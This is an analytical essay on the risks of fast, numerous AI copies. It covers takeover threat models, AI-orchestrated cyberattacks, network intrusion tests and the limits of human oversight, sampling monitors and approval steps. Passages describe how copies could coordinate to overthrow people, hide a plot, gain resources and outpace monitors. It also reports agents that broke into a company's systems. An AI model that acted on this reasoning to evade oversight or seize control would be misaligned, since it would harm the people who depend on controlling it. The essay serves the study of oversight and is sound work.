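Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. His argument is therefore about whether an attack could succeed, not how likely one is. Copies of A all come out of the same training, so if one had a harmful aim, the rest probably would too, whatever their speed or accuracy. Copies that share an aim may still not act on it together, since each sees only its own task. However, Chan and colleagues report that in 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began to coordinate and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

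Resources are harder to get. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, another forum post, points out that an AI of ordinary ability could start an online business as easily as anyone else, but would struggle to earn more than average. It would probably be one of many such systems, and the others would already have taken the best opportunities. System B would do better, because the first to spot an opportunity often gets most of the profit.

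Large numbers also make a plot harder to hide. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of giving the plan away. A thousand copies preparing for 30 days would have a 74% chance of giving nothing away. A million copies would produce about 300 giveaways in the same time, and cutting the error rate to a tenth would still leave about 30.

People might not act on warning signs. Karnofsky expects some, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which a population mostly avoids hopeless local revolts until it sees a real chance of winning. Speed would help the AI copies at that stage because, even if a faster system makes just as many slips over the same work, it leaves people less time to understand them and respond.

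### Power stations and spare parts

Software depends on people to keep it running. According to *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a human-level AI that killed everyone would not last long, because it would have to keep the electricity on and replace its broken hard drives itself. System B is hardly better off than System A, since thinking faster would not enable it to do physical work such as carrying a transformer up a hill.

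Karnofsky replies that the copies could get some people to help by paying, persuading or threatening them. These people could rent buildings and servers, and a fairly small site safe from shutdown could house a very large population of copies. By then, businesses and armies might also have put AI in charge of many robots and weapons. Amodei adds that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

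These replies are more convincing as arguments that AI could take control than that it could cause human extinction. An AI that relies on the staff of power stations would soon lose its electricity if it killed everyone, but it might still take over a government and keep the staff working. Karnofsky's scenario for humanity's total defeat requires robots that can do the physical work, and the number of robots depends on factories and materials as well as on how many copies of the AI are available to design them.

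### The record of people who tried

Many people have tried to conquer the world, and none has succeeded. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* examines which of the likely reasons would also stop a machine. Exhaustion deters most people but might not affect software. An AI that exists in only one place is easier to destroy than a person, because an engineer can delete its files, but it becomes much harder to destroy once it has copied itself elsewhere. Rivals are a problem for both people and machines.

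One reader of the post imagined an attempt to overpower people that faced a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping it. Such an attempt would succeed about once in 23,000 tries, so a single human-level AI would almost certainly fail. The reader thought that one of a thousand such AIs might succeed, but a thousand independent attempts would have only a 4% chance of producing a success, and each failure could warn people.

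Cutting the risk at each obstacle to a tenth of its original level would help far more than making a thousand attempts. System B would have this advantage where the risk came from its own errors, but not where it came from bad luck or a stronger opponent.

People have come closer to achieving smaller aims. In the comments on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, one reader says that very few people who tried to wipe out some part of humanity have succeeded. Another replies that the few successes are more worrying than the failures are reassuring.

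A would-be conqueror also needs followers, who may refuse orders, steal or rebel. Amodei thinks that this dependence limits how repressive today's dictators can be and that AI could remove the limit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that an automated army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

This scenario leads to the same danger but assumes much less than Karnofsky's. The copies don't need a hostile aim of their own, since a person supplies one, and the state supplies the buildings and electricity. They don't need to be fast either. Each officer in a secret police force made up of copies of system A would read messages no faster than a human officer, but the government could run as many as it could afford, and none of them would leak files to a newspaper out of conscience.

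### Restricting actions instead of intelligence

If numbers and access matter this much, making AI less intelligent may be the wrong way to make it safe. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposes restricting what systems know and what they may do. The paper sums up the idea in a formula:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

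Here I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge, and C is control, meaning the actions a system has the permission and tools to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. Control appears in every term, so halving it halves the total, while removing all intelligence lowers the total by at most a third. The second and third terms cover ways to cause harm that don't require much intelligence, such as following a dangerous recipe or inheriting command of a police state.

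The formula builds in its own conclusion, so it illustrates Luuk's view without being evidence for it. Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents test ideas one at a time. An agent picks the best idea available with chance β, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If r is the share of ideas that are productive, then:

chance of picking a productive idea = β + (1 − β) × r

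When one idea in ten is productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 picks a productive one 91% of the time, and an agent with a β of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The cleverer agent therefore advances about 4.8 times as fast. It can't advance more than nine times as fast (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare productive ideas become.

Luuk then made some steps wait for authorisation. In a digital setting, where tests are quick, this cut the cleverer agent's lead from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. That agent had wasted very little time on bad ideas, so it now spent most of its time waiting.

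The simulation varies intelligence and gives every agent the same testing speed, but waiting limits a fast system in much the same way. Suppose a job takes system A 100 hours and system B one hour, plus ten approvals from a person that take eight hours each. A finishes in 180 hours and B in 81, so working 100 times as fast gets the job done only about twice as soon. The approvals protect people only if the approvers can judge what they are approving, which gets harder as systems get faster.

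Luuk accepts that these limits are weakest where everything is digital, as with automatic money transfers, because an attack may be over before anyone can respond. For the most important actions, Luuk recommends physical keys or approval from several people, but expects companies to resist because approvals slow down the systems they sell. Another objection is that every complicated system has some flaw that a clever enough AI will find. Luuk replies that the AI would also have to exploit the flaw before anyone responded, and that whether it could depends on the system.

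The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what an AI can do from the power that people give it, and expect institutions to hand important decisions to AI slowly, after it has proved itself in less important ones. If so, 300 million copies that nobody has put in charge of anything are much less dangerous than one would expect from their number.

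Hospitals and power companies are more likely than technology companies to wait until AI has proved itself. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent hours praising Hitler on the social network X after an update, and people kept asking it for facts. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. Criminals and spies have even less reason to wait.

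### An espionage campaign

Speed and persistence should matter most in cyberattacks, where both the work and the target are digital. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers, who the company believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

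Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human hacker could match. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

If people had to do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same group could attack five to ten times as many targets. That helps a spy who doesn't much mind which target they get into. With a 10% chance of success against each of 30 organisations, the spy would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

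Part of the skill came from the people who chose the targets and built the software that directed the AI. The AI had system B's speed but not its accuracy. It made mistakes such as inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret it had extracted. Anthropic considers this kind of error an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### A simulated company network

A year later, OpenAI's best models could attack a network without such help. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested three of them on a simulated company network named Zero Energy. The network's design had been through a security review, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its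 Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Even under those conditions, the true success rate could be as low as about 78% despite 12 successes in 12 attempts, all of which were on one network.

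Skill made the difference between the models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol also never tires and is much faster than a person, so those advantages were not enough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate set of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the hardest group.

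Once a model can break in, its low cost lets an attacker use it on a large scale. A person paid $400 a day would have to break in within about three and a half hours to cost as little as the median run. A million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs.

The test had no defenders, so it could not show how much speed helps against them. Suppose a security team has a 50% chance of noticing an intruder in any 24 hours. An intruder who needs 5.3 hours will go unnoticed 86% of the time, but one who needs ten times as long will go unnoticed only 22% of the time. However, an intruder that sends several requests a second may attract more attention than a person typing.

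### Defence with the same models

Defenders can use AI too. In the takeover scenario, people would set some copies to guard against the others. Karnofsky thinks this would fail if the guards shared the attackers' aims. Amodei similarly worries that the same fault might appear in all models, because AI companies train them in broadly similar ways. In ordinary cyberattacks, people choose the aims, and the same model can work for either side.

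Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could therefore keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, unlike in biology, where a virus spreads by itself but somebody has to manufacture and deliver each dose of vaccine. Some early evidence supports this. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using leading models to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of similar models for defending public services.

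Defenders may also get the best models first. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, were four to seven months behind the leading models at cyberattacks in early 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. The institute cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless wants organisations to reassess their defences now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

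A few months' head start helps only those who use it, and much of the delay in defence does not depend on how fast a model works. If a company's AI finds a fault in an hour but the company needs 30 days to test the repair and install it everywhere, an AI that searched ten times as fast would shorten the whole process by only 54 minutes.

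## Can people oversee a system that works faster than they do?

People are slow to supervise their own AI systems, just as they are slow to repair faults in their defences. Oversight means people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. People don't get faster at this when the system does, so a faster system either does more work that nobody sees or does more damage before anyone can step in.

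### Nineteen readers for one agent

An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. A person reads about 240 words a minute, so keeping up with it takes:

4,500 words a minute ÷ 240 words a minute = 18.75 readers

About 19 people would have to read at the same time to follow a single copy of the agent. The agent can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time reader works 40, so a company would need to employ about 79 readers.

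GPT-6 Astra averaged only 29 tokens a second on FrontierPhysics. At that rate, the company needs five or six people reading at any time, which means employing 23. If each costs $400 a day, the readers cost $46,000 a week, nearly 18 times the $2,600 it costs to run the model. Few companies would pay that much to supervise a system they bought to save labour.

The estimate is too high for a person who only wants to know what an agent did, because they can skip its reasoning and read its actions. Astra took an action about every 32 seconds, which a person could follow. But the estimate also leaves out the time needed to check the work. Finding a fault in a page of code takes much longer than reading a page of a novel, and the reviewer may have to run the code to be sure.

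Programmers already face this problem. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by the news site Infobae, Anthropic said that its engineers were contributing, on average, over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If one engineer's daily code took an hour to review in 2024, reviewing it as carefully would now take over 45 hours. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, and AI can do some of the reviewing, but Anthropic's engineers can't be reading all of it as closely as they once could.

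### From the first mistake to the stop

Nobody needs to read everything if people can stop the system soon after it goes wrong. The harm it does in the meantime depends on its speed and theirs:

harm before a stop = harm per action × actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to respond)

If an agent starts deleting customer records it should have kept, somebody might notice after 20 minutes and need another 10 to shut it down. An agent that deletes one record a minute would destroy 30 in that time, while one that deletes ten a second would destroy 18,000. To limit the faster agent's damage to 30 records, people would have to notice and stop it within three seconds.

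Even if B goes wrong only a tenth as often as A, it still destroys 60 times as many records overall.

Most overseers check a sample. A reviewer who checks a random 1% of actions has a 1% chance of catching any particular bad one. If there are 100 bad actions, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Both figures are correct only if the reviewer recognises every bad action they check. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has a 0.5% chance of catching any particular bad action and a 39% chance of catching at least one in 100.

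Checking a sample of a system's actions works fairly well if the system keeps making the same small mistake, because catching it once exposes the rest, but it is nearly useless against a single disastrous action. A bank can improve its odds of catching such an action by checking every payment above $10,000 and only a few of the smaller ones, but this requires knowing in advance which actions could be disastrous.

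### How well people keep watch

People also miss faults in work they do look at. Margondai and colleagues review the evidence, starting with *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge pointed out that automating a process leaves people with the hardest parts of the job and takes away the practice they need to stay good at them. People also have to monitor the system, which they do badly. Later research confirms that attention declines the longer someone watches a system that rarely fails.

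People may become less careful when they oversee a system that fails less often. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave recruiters AI tools of different quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If the same is true elsewhere, system B's low error rate will make its remaining errors harder to catch.

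Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

People can also trust a machine too little, and an overseer who overrules a better system at the wrong moments makes it less accurate without making it safer. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that a person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse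 than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of those experiments used much simpler systems than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Permission requests can fail in a similar way. Many programming agents can stop and ask before they run a command. Suppose an engineer answers 300 requests a day, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. A harmful request will arrive about once every 33 working days. Reading each request for 20 seconds would take 100 minutes a day, and for weeks at a time the engineer would get the same results by approving everything unread. The engineer could easily start approving requests out of habit, and would then approve the harmful one too.

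### Why an agent is not like an employee

Managers don't read everything their staff write, yet one employee seldom ruins a company. Google DeepMind used this comparison in a 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company, even if the model had aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned in part that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled people to do the same.

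Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, consider this analogy weak. It depends on three assumptions, and they find that DeepMind's paper establishes none of them:

- Ordinary oversight prevents employees from causing severe harm.
- Companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees.
- AI agents resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight.

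They cite disasters that happened under ordinary oversight as evidence against the first assumption. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update got through the usual checks without anyone having to conceal anything.

The second assumption conflicts with companies' incentives. Close review is expensive, and people trust a system more the longer it works well. Barrett and colleagues expect some companies to remove permission steps to save time. They also doubt that companies can expand review as fast as AI output grows.

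Speed matters most to the third assumption. An AI agent can act faster and on a larger scale than an employee. Many copies can fail in the same way at once, and together they can write more than people could realistically review. An agent may also be so good at a narrow skill, such as programming, that its reviewers can't follow what it has done. DeepMind had raised several of these doubts in its own paper but not resolved them.

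The review shows that DeepMind's argument was incomplete, but not that its oversight was inadequate. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a real decision or had written it as a research exercise. But they are probably right about the analogy. Employees are manageable partly because they are slow. A clerk who misunderstands an instruction at nine has spoiled only a morning's work by noon, and a colleague may well have noticed the mistake by then.

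### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a software fault caused the broker Knight Capital to lose over $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

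In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code used the same software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the installation.

At about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the switch turned on the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

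In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the delay was in their response. Their monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. They could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from, and the program kept trading while they searched for the fault. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

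This is about as close as a real case comes to danger from speed alone. The program had little or no intelligence, and the original mistake was an ordinary human one. A clerk who made the same mistake by hand, entering an order every ten seconds, would have placed 270 unwanted orders in 45 minutes.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helps the US military choose targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. That is at least one target every 86 seconds on average. Checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts if each check took two hours, but only 21 if each took ten minutes. The rate of strikes does not show how much checking took place, because the military may have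 prepared many of the targets before the war.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

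The cause is still in dispute. Both articles rely on an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven had recommended the site as a target. As Erfan and EconoTimes summarise them, Bloomberg's findings make AI one factor among several, although Erfan's headline blames AI, as does the headline of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*.

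Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had not released the results by 26 November.

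These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on the system's recommendation. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer believes the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, in which people and machines share the work.

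It is also unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school. An analyst with an old photograph could make the same mistake at any speed. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to get a newer photograph or question the old one. Erfan writes that the military relied on the system for work that used to take analysts hours, but has not seen the review. The Pentagon has not disclosed how long anyone spent checking this target, which would be important evidence about whether speed was to blame.

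### Limits set in advance

A good objection to worries about reading speeds and reaction times is that people already govern machines that are far too fast for them to watch. A fuse in a house breaks the circuit when the current gets too high, so nobody has to monitor the current and reach for a switch. People decide beforehand, at their own pace, how much current is safe.

Knight's case supports the objection. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the program within about a second, long before anyone understood the problem. A simple comparison of the orders leaving the program with those entering it would also have revealed the fault.

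But someone has to set the limits, connect them and test them. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set limits. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the rule, but their assessment largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The assessment did not cover what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, leftover test data cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without checking more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders.

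Trading halts apply the same idea to a whole market. For most of the trading day, US stock exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. A halt gives people time to think, but it has to respond to the right signal. Knight's orders helped move 37 stocks by more than 10%, which would not have triggered a limit based on the whole index. People also have to use the pause well, and Knight's staff made things worse when they first tried to fix the fault. Some systems can't simply stop, such as an aircraft's autopilot, which has to hand over control to somebody.

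Rate limits cap the number of actions a system can take per minute. If Knight had limited its program to ten trades a second, it would have made 27,000 trades in 45 minutes instead of 4 million. If the loss had fallen in proportion, it would have been about $3 million. A rate limit also slows useful work, so it makes most sense for actions with consequences. An agent could read and reason at full speed but send only one payment a minute. The limit must also cover all the copies together, because 1,000 copies that each send one payment a minute would send 1,000 payments a minute in total.

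Limits set in advance can solve much of the speed problem for money, volume and access, but they do much less where recognising harm takes judgement. A fuse needs only one number, the current at which it blows, but much of what an agent might do wrong can't be reduced to a number. Length and sending cost, for example, don't distinguish a dishonest email from an honest one. A company can limit how many emails an agent sends and to whom, but it can't list every misleading sentence in advance. Similarly, a list of protected buildings protects a school only if someone has put the school on it.

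### Approval for acts that cannot be undone

If human judgement is scarce, it makes sense to save it for irreversible actions. An agent that takes one action every 32 seconds without stopping takes 2,700 a day. If one in 1,000 is irreversible, a person has to approve about three a day and can give each one proper attention. A thousand copies of the agent would need 2,700 approvals a day. At five minutes each, that is 225 hours of work, or about 28 people working eight-hour days. A large company could manage this, though five minutes may not be enough for a serious decision.

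Someone also has to identify the irreversible actions, and some are harder to recognize than a missile launch. Knight's trades were individually small and routine, and the harm came from their total, so a rule that checked each trade separately would have let nearly all of them through.

Even where the action is obvious, approval may not prevent a mistake. If Petraeus is right, a person approved the Minab strike. Someone who sees only the system's recommendation and the outdated image behind it has little chance of catching the error. To catch it, the approver needs information from another source, such as a new photograph, and enough time to look at it. Approvers have the least time when an opponent is also moving quickly. A defender who waits an hour for permission to block a cyberattack may be too late.

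It is often easier to make the action reversible. If a company keeps deleted records for 30 days, the agent that deleted 18,000 of them in half an hour has done little lasting damage, as long as somebody notices within that time. A bank can hold large payments for a day before sending them. These measures don't require people to react faster, but holding payments also delays legitimate ones.

### Reviewers that can keep up

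An AI reviewer can read as fast as the agent writes. If it passes 0.1% of the text on to people, they have 4.5 words a minute to read from an agent that writes 4,500, and one person can cover 53 such agents. A thousand agents then need about 19 human readers at a time, the same number needed to read everything one agent writes.

After the Minab school strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could work well if the AI compares each target with recent images. But if it receives the same outdated intelligence as the system it is checking, it may just confirm the mistake more quickly.

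An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, since different models often give the same wrong answers. Barrett and colleagues add that if AI helps write the monitoring software and activity logs that people later use to supervise AI, a fault in the AI could weaken those safeguards too.

Researchers have tested several ways for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and Margondai and colleagues describe the results as mixed. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), two capable models argued for opposite answers before a weaker judge who lacked some relevant information. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 88%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that the gains shrank or disappeared in other settings. Both experiments concern a gap in ability more than speed, but they matter here because an AI reviewer's warnings are useful only if the people who receive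 them can tell which ones are right.

Ordinary software can check only what somebody has defined exactly, but for those checks it makes a better second check, because it did not learn from the same data as the agent and is unlikely to fail in the same way. The proof checker that Axiom's agents used is one example, and the comparison of orders that Knight lacked would have been another.

### What the law will require

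The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
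- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work.

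Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the date that applies to them will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

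The article's demand for effective oversight is sensible, but it doesn't specify how quickly people must be able to intervene or how many faults they must catch. A stop button alone might not have saved Knight, whose staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knowing about automation bias does not eliminate it. Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people largely could not do what the policies asked. Such rules can make a flawed system look safe. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* warns that a checklist may have a similar weakness. An inspector can easily confirm that the overseers were trained and that a stop button exists without learning whether they would press it in time.

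Margondai and colleagues would rather measure how well the overseers perform, by planting known errors in a system's work and counting how many the reviewers find. If a company plants 50 errors in a month and its reviewers find 20, they are probably missing more than half of the real errors of the same kind. The company could also measure speed by triggering a harmless fault without warning and timing how long the staff take to stop the system. If they need ten minutes and the system takes ten actions a second, it will take about 6,000 actions before it stops, and the company can work out beforehand whether it could undo them.

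## Would faster AI researchers make AI progress much faster?

Drills and planted errors test how well people oversee current AI systems. But AI systems increasingly do the research that produces the next system, and if new systems start to arrive much sooner, people will have less time to learn how each one fails. How much sooner they arrive depends on whether faster researchers produce faster progress.

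### Two kinds of explosion

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gave machines the advantage in "speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and people the advantage in imagination, so he did not think computers lacked speed.

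Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes Good's argument from an argument for a speed explosion, in which machines become faster but no cleverer. Chalmers credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence* in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems of human ability take over the work of designing them. After two years the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months:

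2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After ten doublings, just under four years have passed and the designers think 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into the four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the process at some point, but thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near them.

Either explosion could happen without the other. A pure speed explosion would start with something like system A and end with an extremely fast version of system B.

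An intelligence explosion also requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and describes how it might fail. If a 10% gain in one generation led to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

### How the growth model works

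Solomonoff's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In most fields, later improvements take more work than earlier ones, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues use a model from economics that allows for this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing power a system needs to reach a given result. dA/dt is how fast A is improving.
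- E is research effort, meaning the total work of all the researchers.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed research team adds the same amount to A each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

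While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, better software also means more researchers, because the same computers can run more copies. If E rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. For example, with a λ of 0.7 and a β of 1, each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before.

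Chan and colleagues take a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025 for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take:

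4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The fifth doubling takes a month and a half, and the ninth takes about two weeks. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

### How far to trust the 17 months

The central estimates of r in the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), so r could well be below 1 in two of the three areas.

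Chan and colleagues give reasons why r could be lower or higher than these estimates. Computing power grew rapidly over the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make their estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting people who published papers, which is crude because much of the work happens inside companies that don't publish it.

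A λ of 1.40 is surprising, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the usual version of the model, in which λ cannot exceed 1 because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. So the doubt about λ affects when the acceleration happens but not whether it happens, which depends on r.

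Ord also points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. The labour could all come from copies of a system no cleverer than a person. The equation also has only one number for research effort, so one researcher working ten times as fast counts the same as ten researchers working at the ordinary speed.

### A thought experiment with three companies

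A 2025 blog post by Greenblatt and Lifland, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approaches the question without an equation. It imagines three AI companies that have the same total computing power but very different staff:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Skill | Nobody above today's median | Same mix as a leading AI company | All world-class |

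AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies of an AI researcher as good as the best human researcher, each working 50 times as fast. SlowCorp illustrates a similar change in the opposite direction.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match its progress in a tenth of a year or less, which would make NormalCorp at least ten times as productive. They argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should raise productivity by at least as large a factor, and their best guess is 20.

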